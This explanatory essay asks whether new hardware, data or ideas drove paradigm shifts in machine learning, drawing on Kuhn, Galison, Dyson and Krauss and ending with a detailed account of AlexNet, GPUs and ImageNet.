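# Hardware, data and compute as gatekeepers of paradigm change in machine learning

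## What does it mean for hardware or data to hold back a new approach?

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following instructions that a person wrote. Its dominant methods have changed several times. Most of today's systems are neural networks, and research on them uses many chips and a lot of computing time, energy and data collected from the world. These are its physical inputs. An input holds back an approach when researchers have the idea, or could easily have it, but the approach fails, loses to a rival or arrives late because the input is scarce. To tell these three outcomes apart, it helps to know how a neural network uses hardware and data.

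### Training, compute and GPUs

A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula arranged in layers. It turns input numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into output numbers, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". The layers are made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum after a small adjustment. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the scores are useless. Training repeatedly shows the network an example, compares its output with the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Backpropagation is the usual way to calculate these shifts. It starts from the error at the output and corrects the weights layer by layer back towards the input (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*).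 After enough examples, the network learns patterns that nobody wrote by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the early layers of an image network respond to edges and simple shapes, and the deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces.

Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. A layer with 1,000 incoming numbers and 1,000 neurons has a million weights, which fit in a table, or matrix, of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. To run a batch of examples through the layer, the computer multiplies the matrix of examples by the matrix of weights. It repeats this for every layer and every batch, forwards and then backwards.

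The bill is easy to estimate. Going forwards, each weight costs one multiplication and one addition per example. Going backwards costs twice as much, because the computer has to find out how the error depends on the layer's weights and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before needs for its own correction. That makes six operations per weight per example. For language models, whose examples are tokens (words or pieces of words), *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives the rule as

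training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, though people also use the word for the chips that perform them. At six operations per weight per token, training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. *How to Think About TPUs* lists the rated speed of the TPU v5p, one of Google's AI chips, as about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that speed, one chip would need about four years and a thousand chips about a day and a half, if none of them had to wait for data. That is a small model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, estimates that training Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 8,000 times as much.

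The same formula also includes data. The general version in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* multiplies the compute for a forward and backward pass by the number of examples and the number of times training goes through them, so more data means more compute. Large networks need many examples because, with only a few, they can fit the ones they have seen and still go wrong on new ones. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two curves: one type of model does better when data is scarce, and another overtakes it when data is plentiful. Deep networks, which have many layers, typically follow the second pattern. The same method can therefore appear to fail or succeed depending on how many examples its inventors could get.

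The usual chip for the job is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, which engineers first built to draw three-dimensional scenes. An ordinary processor (a CPU) runs a few tens of sequences of instructions at once, each as fast as possible, while a GPU runs thousands more slowly and gets much more done in total. According to NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs, a GPU devotes more of its transistors to calculation than a CPU does, and fewer to storing data close at hand and managing the order of work. Matrix multiplication suits a GPU because the chip can work out each entry of the result without waiting for the others, and because it uses each number it fetches from memory many times. Two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 hold two million numbers, but multiplying them takes a billion multiplications, so each number is used a thousand times. A method that used each number only once after fetching it would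 leave most of a GPU idle.

### Paradigms, and improvements within them

The word "paradigm" in this sense comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that a science spends most of its time in "normal" periods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, one function of the paradigm during these periods is to supply puzzles for scientists to solve. Now and then a new paradigm replaces the old one.

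In machine learning, a paradigm is the set of methods, standard problems and measures of success that the field shares for a time. The definition includes measures because researchers in this field settle arguments by scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" that researchers justify a new algorithm largely by beating the best existing result on a benchmark, a standard test with fixed data and scoring. Kuhn's account of paradigms does not fit machine learning perfectly. Dotan and Milli point out that theories, which are central for Kuhn, play a much smaller part here. Researchers instead share a commitment to a type of model and the belief that its success on some problems will carry over to others.

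*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) illustrates three of these paradigms mostly or entirely with medical diagnosis. From the late 1960s to the late 1980s, researchers built expert systems. A specialist told an engineer that excess bilirubin leads to high pallor, the engineer entered this as an if-then rule, and the program chained such rules together. Getting reliable knowledge out of experts could take years, and the systems became brittle as they grew. In the next paradigm, the program learned from past records, but people still had to describe each scan using features such as "inflammation" or "large spots on the liver". A statistical method then learned how those features were related to the disease. With deep learning, people no longer had to choose the features, because the network learns them from the raw image.

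The scarce resource has changed from one paradigm to the next. Experts' time limited expert systems, while statistical classifiers depended on people who could design good features and label the cases. Deep networks need much less of that labour but far more data and computation, so the availability of data and hardware matters most for the paradigm that now dominates.

Most research improves methods inside a paradigm, and large gains do not by themselves show that the paradigm has changed. In the ImageNet contest, teams competed to label photographs. The 2010 and 2011 winners fed hand-designed features to a support vector machine, a statistical classifier. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives their error rates as 28.2% and 25.8%. A deep network won in 2012 with 16.4%, and the new approach replaced the old one, with deep networks making up the vast majority of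 the 2013 entries. From 2013 to 2014 the winning error fell from 11.7% to 6.7%, a proportionally larger cut than in 2012, but the paradigm stayed the same because almost every team used the same general kind of network.

A loss in the value of people's existing skills is a better sign of replacement. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed the careers of more than 5,000 researchers who had been active at the top machine-learning conferences in the decade before the shift. Those who stayed close to their earlier topics published more, but after 2012 their work had less citation impact. This is a correlation from a single episode, though the paper checks it against rival explanations such as the popularity of the new topics. It fits the idea that a new paradigm devalues expertise in the old one, which we would not expect an improvement within a paradigm to do.

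### Necessary, selective and pace-setting inputs

An input is *necessary* if the approach cannot work without it. For example, a program might learn to predict landslides from the faint vibrations of a hillside in the weeks before it gives way. If nobody has ever put sensors on hillsides, the program has no data to learn from, and no improvement to the program can make up for that. An approach usually needs a minimum amount of a necessary input. Recordings of three landslides might be as useless as none, while recordings of three thousand might be plenty.

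An input is *selective* if it favours one workable approach over another. Suppose two translation programs are equally good and perform the same number of operations. One consists of big matrix multiplications. The other reads from scattered places in memory, in a different order for each sentence. On GPUs the first trains in a day and the second in a month, so every laboratory adopts the first. On a chip with very fast memory and few calculating units, the second might train faster. Hooker (2020) named this phenomenon in *The Hardware Lottery*, which describes cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software and not because it is better. Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025), in *How to Scale Your Model*, remark that promising designs for large models routinely fail because they cannot run efficiently on many chips, or because nobody puts in the work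 to make them do so. The two curves of Dotan and Milli imply that data can be selective too, since a field with small datasets will prefer the model that learns from little data.

An input is *pace-setting* if it governs how fast researchers can test ideas. Suppose a laboratory has a list of 100 possible changes to its training method. Exactly one is a breakthrough, but the laboratory can't tell which without testing them, and each test occupies its only cluster of chips for a week. Finding the breakthrough would take about 50 weeks on average, or about five with ten clusters. The extra clusters would bring the discovery forward without changing the breakthrough or the chips it could run on. Real laboratories are not so different. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) repeats the organization's estimate that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute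 for research and experiments rather than for the final training runs of the models it released.

One input can play several roles at once, and its role can change. A GPU may be necessary for a network of a certain size, favor one design of that size over another, and limit how many variants a student can try before a deadline. So a claim like "GPUs caused deep learning" is hard to judge without knowing which role the speaker means.

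### Two counterfactual tests

Two questions help to separate the role of the idea from the role of the inputs. The first, the old-inputs test, is whether the idea would have worked with the old inputs. The second, the no-idea test, is whether the new inputs would have produced the change without the idea.

Two questions help distinguish a missing idea from missing hardware or data. Would the idea have worked with the old hardware and data? Would the new hardware and data have improved the old methods just as much? If only the first answer is yes, the field lacked the idea, and new chips or data at most tipped researchers' choice of approach or helped them find it sooner. If only the second is yes, the new hardware or data explains the progress. If both are no, the idea and the inputs are complements, so more of one is of little use without the other. If both are yes, they are substitutes,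 and either would have been enough.

Researchers can do much of this today. For the old-inputs test, they can train a modern network with only the images and computing power a laboratory had twenty years ago. For the no-idea test, they can give an old method all the new data and chips. There are also occasional historical examples. In the 2011 ImageNet contest, the team that won the task of locating objects trained its support vector machine on a GPU, so having a GPU was not enough to make researchers abandon the old paradigm. But one entry is little evidence of what the old methods might have achieved after a decade of work on GPUs.

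The tests have limits. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Part of the difficulty is that judging whether an idea "worked" requires a fixed standard, and paradigm changes alter the standard. Dotan and Milli argue that ImageNet drew the field towards judging models where data and compute are abundant, which is where deep networks do best. A researcher who cared about learning from fifty examples might have ranked the same models differently. "With the old inputs" is also ambiguous. If a training run takes a day on new chips and three years on old ones, the idea would have worked on the old ones in principle, but nobody would have started the run. In that case the new chips were strongly pace-setting but not strictly necessary.

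Even a firm finding that both were needed leaves the timing open. Hsu writes of deep networks, large datasets and GPUs that each needed the others. Grant that completely, and it still does not say what the field was waiting for in any given year. If an approach needs an idea, a chip and a dataset, it can start only when the last of them arrives:

date of the change = the latest of (date of the idea, date of the chip, date of the dataset)

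Suppose a new approach needs an idea that dates from 1990, a chip from 2007 and a dataset from 2009. The dataset determined when the change happened, because it arrived last. Had the chip come ten years sooner, the change would still have happened in 2009. If the idea had instead come in 2015, it would have determined the date, even though the approach needed the same three things.

In practice, these dates are less clear-cut because they depend on one another. Dotan and Milli describe how companies responded to the popularity of deep learning by building software and chips for it. Austin and colleagues note that chip designers have to predict what algorithms will look like two or three years ahead. An input may therefore come last because few people believed in the idea that would have made it worth building. The date of an idea can also be unclear, since decades may pass between a first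 sketch on paper and a version that trains reliably.

### Why the answer matters for automated research

Automated research means AI systems that propose, run and judge machine-learning experiments with little human help. A laboratory with one such system can copy it far faster than a university can train new researchers, but it cannot copy the chips that the copies run on, which may be the same chips that the experiments need. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, which is fast for an industry that makes physical things, and that a data centre drawing a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a study of models that propose improvements to other models, counts as costs both the GPU time of the real experiments, at $14.208 an hour for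 each NVIDIA B200 chip, and the price of predictions by another model, GPT-6-sol.

How much the copies achieve depends on the role of the input that stays fixed. In the laboratory with 100 ideas and one cluster, ten times as many researchers would still run one test a week. They would gain by choosing tests better, since correctly ruling out half the ideas in advance would cut the average wait from about 50 weeks to about 25. They would gain more by finding a way to run each test on a tenth of the chips. The landslide program may have no such workaround. Its data arrives when hillsides move, and until somebody installs sensors and waits, a million copies of the best researcher would have nothing to train on. Software researchers can do more when the fixed input is selective. For example, they could rewrite the translation program that the GPUs ruled out as matrix multiplications, if the idea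 behind it allows that.

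## Do scientific revolutions come from new tools or new ideas?

Historians of science were debating the roles of ideas and equipment well before neural networks were trained on GPUs. Kuhn's followers attribute scientific revolutions to new concepts, while a rival camp, drawing on the historian of physics Peter Galison, attributes them to new instruments. Both camps take their cases from physics, chemistry and biology, and only some of their arguments apply to machine learning.

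### Anomaly, crisis and a new scheme

Kuhn's revolutions begin with an anomaly, a result that researchers working within the paradigm had no reason to expect. Most anomalies do not threaten the paradigm. In one of Kuhn's examples, retold in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* (Parker, 2018), Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Two astronomers kept the theory and worked out that an unknown planet must be pulling on Uranus, which led to the discovery of Neptune. But if serious anomalies pile up and resist explanation, the field enters a crisis. Kuhn (1962) holds that a revolution requires a sense that the paradigm has stopped working. Even then, researchers give up a paradigm only when they have another to replace it. The new paradigm changes the questions they ask and the meaning of their terms, so its followers and those of the old paradigm have trouble understanding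 each other.

Kuhn's account of the discovery of oxygen shows how much weight he puts on concepts. Chemists in the 1770s believed that things gave off a substance called phlogiston when they burned. Joseph Priestley heated red oxide of mercury, collected the gas that came off, and decided in 1775 that it was ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual. Antoine Lavoisier worked with the same gas and by 1777 had concluded that it was a distinct substance, one of the two main parts of the atmosphere. In the chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, Kuhn attributes the difference to what Lavoisier already suspected. In 1772 Lavoisier had left a sealed note with the French Academy recording his conviction that burning bodies absorb part of the air. Priestley had no such suspicion and never accepted the new theory.

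Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* mostly puts ideas before tools, because researchers use the paradigm to decide which tools are worth building. Charles Coulomb, for example, found the law of electrical attraction with apparatus that measured the force between two small charges. Earlier experimenters had used ordinary pan balances and found no simple regularity. Coulomb designed his apparatus differently because electrical theorists already held that every particle of "electric fluid" acted on every other at a distance. Similarly, the Atwood machine gave the first clear demonstration of Newton's second law almost a century after Newton published it, and its measurements would have meant nothing without his book.

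X-rays are a less clear case. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was doing routine work with a cathode-ray tube when a screen some distance away began to glow. No crisis in physics led to the discovery. The tubes were common in European laboratories, and Kuhn reasons that other experimenters must have been producing X-rays for some time without knowing it. At least one had seen the glow without discovering its cause. So the equipment was necessary for the discovery but not sufficient. Kuhn's explanation is that scientists who use apparatus in a standard way assume that only certain things can happen.

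### Galison's instruments and Dyson's count

Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997) tells the history of particle physics through its detectors, which it divides into two traditions. Image detectors, such as the cloud chamber and the bubble chamber, make a particle's track visible, and one good picture can settle an argument. Logic detectors, such as the Geiger counter and the spark chamber, register electrically whether a particle has passed, and physicists argue from the statistics of many events. Each tradition had its own skills, passed from teacher to student, and its own idea of what an experimenter does. Physicists in the logic tradition rejected Luis Alvarez's factory-style bubble chamber partly because they wanted to keep control of their own experiments. The traditions merged in the last quarter of the twentieth century.

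In his outline for the review symposium *What can particle physicists count on?* (1999), Galison writes that theory, experiment and instruments each change at their own rhythm, so a break in one need not be a break in the others. This is the book's main lesson for other fields. Instruments also draw on work outside particle physics: the cloud chamber grew out of attempts to imitate weather, and some detector builders had worked on wartime radar and then on computer memories. Galison offers this as a way of writing history, not as a law that tools cause revolutions.

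The physicist Freeman Dyson came closer to stating such a law. In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), he counted six major concept-driven revolutions in the past 500 years, those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein, in addition to quantum mechanics, which he says Kuhn took as a model. He counted about twenty tool-driven ones. Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions* reproduces a talk in which Dyson repeats the count and says that a new concept explains old things in new ways, while a new tool leads to the discovery of new things that need explaining.

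Dyson's ratio of twenty revolutions driven by tools to seven driven by ideas is hard to check, because he names only two of the twenty: Galileo's use of the telescope, and Francis Crick and James Watson's use of X-ray diffraction to find the structure of DNA. The ratio also depends heavily on what one counts, as both examples show. Galileo's observations are famous partly because they supported the theory of Copernicus, which Dyson counts as a revolution driven by ideas. And as Parker points out, Watson and Crick overthrew no earlier paradigm, so Kuhn would not have called their work a revolution.

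Dyson returned to the subject in *Science* in 2012, arguing that tools drive revolutions at least as much as ideas do. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, replying in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, agreed, reasoning that theorists can treat the simplest molecule, with two nuclei and one electron, from first principles but need a chain of approximations for anything larger. So chemists have learned most of what they know about molecular structure from X-ray diffraction and magnetic resonance. Jogalekar expects fields that study complicated objects to advance through tools for a while and then be ready for a new concept.

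Dyson was less one-sided than the count suggests. Quotewise attributes to him the line "Both pictures are true and neither is complete", and the longer passage in *Kuhn and Galison* (2019) calls the disagreement largely a matter of emphasis. In one important case Dyson even sided with Kuhn. Henri Poincaré and Albert Einstein arrived at equivalent versions of relativity in 1905, and both knew a lot about synchronising clocks. Poincaré worked for the French office that used telegraphed time signals to make maps, and Einstein examined patents in Bern, where the office approved fourteen on electric clocks and time signals in 1904. Poincaré kept the ether, the invisible medium that was supposed to carry light, but Einstein rejected it. Galison's book on the two men argues that tools, ideas and philosophy merged. Dyson reviewed it for The New York Review of Books in 2003 and replied that ideas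 must have made the difference, since both men knew the technology equally well.

That is a good argument about why Einstein went further than Poincaré, but it doesn't show whether either of them would have got as far without telegraphs and railway clocks. Comparing people who have the same tools shows what ideas add, but not how much the tools contribute.

### What 761 discoveries can show

Alexander Krauss, a researcher at the London School of Economics, has tried to replace this kind of counting with data. The sample consists of 761 discoveries: all 533 that won a Nobel Prize in science between 1901 and 2022, and 228 others from seven textbooks that list the 100 greatest scientists and their discoveries. Krauss identified the methods and instruments behind each discovery from the publication that announced it.

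Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, reports that all the discoveries required sophisticated methods or instruments, a wide category whose examples are statistical methods, particle accelerators and X-ray methods. By contrast, a quarter of the discoveries since 1900 lacked at least one part of the textbook method of observing, experimenting and testing a hypothesis. Krauss's book *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* makes the stronger claim that new methods and instruments *triggered* the discoveries. According to a summary of a related paper on AcademicJobs, a careers site, 25% of the Nobel discoveries came from people who built the tool themselves and 47% from people who adopted someone else's, while in the other 28% the tool was the discovery. The gap between tool and discovery averaged 30 years in the 1800s. After 1975, 51% of discoveries came within four years of the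 tool.

A list of successes has an obvious hole in it. Suppose scientists invent 1,000 new methods and 50 of them lead to a major discovery. Anyone who looks back from the 50 discoveries will find a new method behind every one, although a new method had only a 5% chance of leading anywhere. The list would look just the same if the chance had been 50%. In symbols, the sample tells us about

P(new method | discovery)

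and the claim that tools trigger discoveries needs

P(discovery | new method)

which nobody can calculate without also counting the methods that led to nothing. A historian who went through the same 761 cases looking for new ideas would probably find one in nearly all of them too.

The shrinking gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would shrink as new methods became more frequent even if they had no effect on when discoveries were made. If useful methods appear at random, once every 30 years on average, a scientist who makes a discovery on an arbitrary date with the newest method will be using one about 30 years old on average. If they appear every four years, it will be about four years old. According to AcademicJobs, Krauss also ran regressions and quasi-experimental tests, which may answer part of this objection, but they can't supply the missing failures.

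The word "method" also covers ideas. According to AcademicJobs, statistical methods come top of Krauss's list, and a statistical method is an idea, even if it may need paper or a computer to be useful. Krauss also finds that 6% of the discoveries since 1900 involved no observation, so any methods behind them were presumably mathematical or theoretical. And where the tool was itself the discovery, saying that the discovery needed the tool adds nothing. The data support a narrower claim, that major discoveries usually rest on specialised techniques and that in nearly half of the Nobel cases the discoverer took the technique from someone else.

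### The case against tools in neuroscience

The philosopher John Bickle has argued that real revolutions in neuroscience come from new experimental tools, not from the crises Kuhn described. Parker, a physiologist, reviewed the field's history and found little evidence for this.

Until the end of the eighteenth century, most physicians thought that a fluid called animal spirits flowed down hollow nerves and inflated the muscles. Experimenters had found that a muscle and its nerve still contracted when cut off from the brain, and that the muscle did not swell. Defenders of the old view explained these findings away until Luigi Galvani's experiments on frogs made electricity a serious alternative. Better instruments for recording nerve signals came afterwards, to answer questions that the new paradigm had raised. Hermann von Helmholtz needed new equipment to measure the speed of a nerve signal,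 but he said that the field had been held back by its assumption that the speed was infinite, not by a lack of technique. Tools contributed even less to the shift towards the idea that different parts of the brain's surface do different jobs. That shift owed much to Franz Joseph Gall's theory about the bumps on people's skulls, which was wrong in its details.

Parker's most telling example is the Golgi stain, which everyone agrees was essential. It makes nerve cells stand out under a microscope, which made it possible to argue about their structure but did not settle the argument. Camillo Golgi thought the cells formed one continuous net, while Santiago Ramón y Cajal used the same stain to argue that they were separate. Cajal did improve the stain, but Parker gives more credit to his decision to look at simpler and younger nervous systems, where the cells were easier to tell apart.

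Parker treats optogenetics the same way. This technique lets researchers switch on chosen nerve cells with light. One well-publicised experiment used it to find cells that control thirst, in a part of the brain that scientists had linked to drinking since at least 1970. The experiment added detail to a known idea. Ed Boyden, who helped develop optogenetics, wrote in 2015 that it had not led to any major paradigm shift.

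This argument is partly about how to define a revolution. Parker follows Kuhn in requiring a change of concepts, so a tool that transforms laboratory work but leaves the textbook account unchanged doesn't count. That standard is too strict for machine learning, which has little theory to overthrow and where a new technique can replace an old one without refuting anything.

### GPUs and benchmarks as instruments

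A GPU differs from a telescope because the network that researchers study is itself the calculation the chip performs, whereas Jupiter's moons exist whether or not anyone observes them. The closest equivalent in a physics laboratory is apparatus that produces a phenomenon, such as Röntgen's tube, which produced the X-rays that his screen revealed. But an ordinary lamp would not have produced X-rays however long Röntgen waited, while an ordinary processor with enough memory and time can do the same multiplications as a GPU and produce practically the same network. The GPU makes the calculation cheap and quick enough to try.

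Simulations in physics raise a similar difficulty. Galison describes a student who earns a doctorate by simulating part of a detector that may never exist, and he calls the work part theory and part experiment. Training a network is also a calculation that people treat as an experiment. But unlike the student's program, which represents a detector, a network doesn't have to represent anything, so its errors on a set of photographs are facts about the network itself.

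This changes what a tool-driven revolution would mean, because the tools Dyson described revealed new things in nature, while faster chips let researchers build new things and then try to understand how they work. Jogalekar's point about complexity may still apply, since nobody can predict from first principles how well a network with billions of weights will perform. Researchers have to train it to find out, so they depend on the equipment.

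Benchmarks, such as the ImageNet contest, are much closer to ordinary instruments. A benchmark measures a system that already exists, and like other instruments it can mislead. Priestley and Lavoisier both checked their samples of oxygen with a standard test for the "goodness of air", mixing the gas with a fixed amount of nitric oxide over water and measuring what was left. The test used too little nitric oxide to distinguish oxygen clearly from ordinary air, so both at first took the gas for air. When Priestley later used four times as much nitric oxide, nearly all of the gas disappeared.

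Machine translation has had a similar problem. For years researchers scored systems with BLEU, which counts how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023) recalls an early warning that BLEU might favour systems that build their translations out of stored phrases. A system that worked differently could then have looked worse than it was. Kuhn's argument about apparatus applies here almost unchanged, since the dominant methods and the test can suit each other.

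BLEU differs greatly from the telescope because it changed what it measured. Translation researchers soon began training their systems directly on BLEU, whereas a telescope does not affect how Jupiter's moons move. Saphra and colleagues also describe models that had seen test questions during training, which made their progress look greater than it was. When a field trains its systems on the measure it uses to judge them, a better score can mean a better system or just a closer fit to the test.

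Galison's point about separate rhythms fits machine learning with the least adjustment. The GPU came from computer graphics, much as particle physicists took electronics from radar, and we can infer little from its date about the state of neural-network research at the time. Kuhn's point about Coulomb also applies, though more to the chips that companies later designed for neural networks than to the first GPUs. Krauss's numbers are harder to use because both GPUs and backpropagation would count as methods in that scheme. Deep learning would therefore count as a success for new methods whether the chip or the mathematics had made the difference.

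The crisis stage of Kuhn's account fits machine learning worst. Statistical translation was the dominant approach before neural networks, and Saphra and colleagues describe its last decade as one of seemingly unbeatable growth. But the growth was getting expensive. A chart that Google's Franz Och presented in 2005 showed that each equal gain in accuracy required twice as much training text. Once researchers were using all the computing power they had, the next doubling meant paying for twice the hardware or waiting for it to get cheaper. If this was a crisis, it was one of cost, because no result had contradicted the statistical approach and it would have kept improving with enough text and machines.

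## Was the 2012 deep-learning breakthrough due to GPUs and ImageNet or to new ideas?

AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, is named after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it at the University of Toronto with Ilya Sutskever, a fellow graduate student, and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton. Its basic design was more than twenty years old, but it also included some newer ideas. It was trained on graphics cards sold for video games, using a collection of photographs that few researchers had asked for. The collection existed only because one researcher had an unpopular idea about what the field needed. New ideas therefore contributed to the breakthrough, along with chips and data.

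### The winning network

The contest gave every team about 1.2 million training photographs, roughly a thousand for each of 1,000 categories. Each program then named five categories for each test photograph. The top-5 error is the share of test photographs for which none of the five was correct. The top-1 error counts only the first guess.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes a network with eight layers and about 60 million weights that trained for five to six days on two NVIDIA GTX 580 cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. Their entry in that year's ImageNet competition had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which combined several classifiers trained on hand-designed features.

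The 15.3% error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. Averaging five networks without the extra images gave 16.4%. A single network trained only on the contest's images got 18.2%, still eight percentage points better than the runner-up.

AlexNet is a convolutional network. In its first five layers, each neuron receives numbers from only a small patch of the layer below, and neurons at different positions share sets of weights, called filters. The computer slides each filter across the image, so a filter for vertical edges responds to them wherever they appear. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which takes 96 × 11 × 11 × 3 weights, or about 35,000. Connecting each of that layer's 290,400 neurons to all 150,528 input numbers would have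 taken about 44 billion weights. The saving depends on the assumption that a pattern useful in one part of a photograph is useful in every other part. This assumption is built into the network, so it doesn't have to be learned from examples.

The second important feature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Older networks passed each neuron's sum through an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat for large sums. On the flat parts, changing a weight hardly changes the output, so training gets little guidance about which way to shift it. A ReLU leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

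f(x) = max(0, x)

Two other techniques deal with overfitting, in which a network fits its training images closely but fails on new ones. This was a serious danger with 60 million weights and 1.2 million images. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the images. Krizhevsky cropped random 224-by-224-pixel squares from 256-by-256-pixel images and mirrored some of them, which gave 2,048 versions of each image, though very similar ones. He also varied the colours. Dropout switches off each neuron in certain layers with a probability of one half at each training step, so that no neuron can depend on particular others being present.

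Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the effect of some of these features but not all:

| Feature | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| ReLU | A small four-layer network reached a set training error six times faster |
| Second GPU, allowing a larger network | 1.2 points off top-5 error |
| Damping neurons whose neighbours respond strongly | 1.2 points off top-5 error |
| Overlapping pooling (summarising overlapping patches) | 0.3 points off top-5 error |
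| Varying the colours | More than 1 point off top-1 error |
| Cropping and mirroring | No figure; "substantial overfitting" without it |
| Dropout | No figure; "substantial overfitting" without it |
| Averaging predictions over ten crops of each test image | 1.3 points off top-5 error |

The small refinements cannot explain the win. On the 2010 contest's images, the best earlier published error was 25.7%, and a single network without ten-crop averaging had an error of 18.3%. Adding back the 2.7 points gained from the second GPU, the damping and the overlapping pooling gives 21%, assuming the effects add up. That would still have been a clear record. Most of the gain therefore came from training a deep convolutional network on many images while controlling overfitting. There is no figure for how much the two techniques that did most to control overfitting reduced the error.

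ReLU, an idea from 2010, matters in a different way because it shortened training, as faster chips would have. If the sixfold speed-up carried over to the full network, each training run would have taken about a month with the older activation function instead of under a week.

### Neural networks on graphics cards

Convolutional networks date from Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980. Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, and by the end of the decade Yann LeCun had used it to train convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, LeCun's technology at one point read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States. A network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers, only one fewer than AlexNet, but a thousandth as many weights (60,000).

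Researchers began training neural networks on GPUs around 2005, when they still had to write the calculations as a series of drawing operations. The gains were modest. In 2007 NVIDIA released CUDA, which let people program its GPUs in a language much like C. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, intended it for uses such as weather simulation and oil exploration, not neural networks, and investors disliked the expense.

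Three years later, Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, used a GPU to settle whether plain backpropagation really didn't work in networks with many layers or just needed longer. It had seemed to fail because the corrections shrink on their way back from the output, so many researchers trained deep networks in stages, starting with methods that needed no labels. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues left out convolution and trained ordinary fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, slightly deforming the images on every pass. The best network had 12 million weights. After 114.5 hours of training, it misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, a record at the time.

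The graphics card ran the training steps 40 times as fast as the computer's ordinary processor, which would have needed about six months. The paper concludes that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". That conclusion is well supported for this benchmark, since the algorithm was decades old and the image deformations were already in use. Training on the GPU also showed that researchers had been wrong about what their old algorithm could do.

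A year later the same group moved on to convolutional networks. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, used GTX 480 and GTX 580 cards, the latter being the model used to train AlexNet. For their largest networks, one pass through the training images took 35 minutes on a GPU and more than 35 hours on a CPU. Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011*, lists four contests that Cireşan's networks won between May 2011 and September 2012. In the best known, on recognising traffic signs, their error rate was 0.56%. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey also by Jürgen Schmidhuber, reports that this was half the error rate of human test subjects and a sixth that of the best method without neural networks. Schmidhuber ran the project and is not a neutral judge of its importance, but Hsu also credits the project with four wins.

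Deep convolutional networks on GPUs were outperforming competing methods more than a year before AlexNet. By February 2012, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber had reported in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* that their networks could match people at reading digits and traffic signs. Computer vision as a whole did not change course, which Hsu attributes to the datasets being too small to convince researchers.

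Results on ordinary photographs support this. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, each 32 pixels square. Cireşan's 2011 network had an error of 19.51% on it, compared with the previous best of 20.40%. A lead of less than one point was too small to give researchers a reason to abandon methods they had spent their careers on. The ImageNet contest had 24 times as many training images, and AlexNet, which used 49 times as many pixels from each, led by eleven points. AlexNet was also a better network than Cireşan's, so the data doesn't explain the whole difference between the two leads.

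### Why ImageNet existed

Fei-Fei Li was not working on neural networks or GPUs when she created ImageNet. As a doctoral student, she had built Caltech 101, a set of about 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had seen recognition programs improve when trained on it. She then came across an estimate that people recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object and decided to collect pictures of nearly all of them. Hsu dates the start of the project to 2006.

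Most of Li's colleagues thought this was a mistake. Researchers were competing to design better algorithms for small datasets and doubted that existing algorithms could make use of millions of images. Understanding AI, drawing on Li's memoir, reports that a mentor told Li to grow with the field and not leap so far ahead of it. Li first planned to find candidate pictures through Google's image search and pay students to check them, but worked out that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small online tasks, cut the time to two years. Three people checked each of the 14 million images.

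The finished dataset got a poster at a 2009 conference instead of a talk. Li started the annual contest in 2010 to attract attention, but the first two winners improved only slightly on existing work, and the number of entries fell in the second year. Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right.

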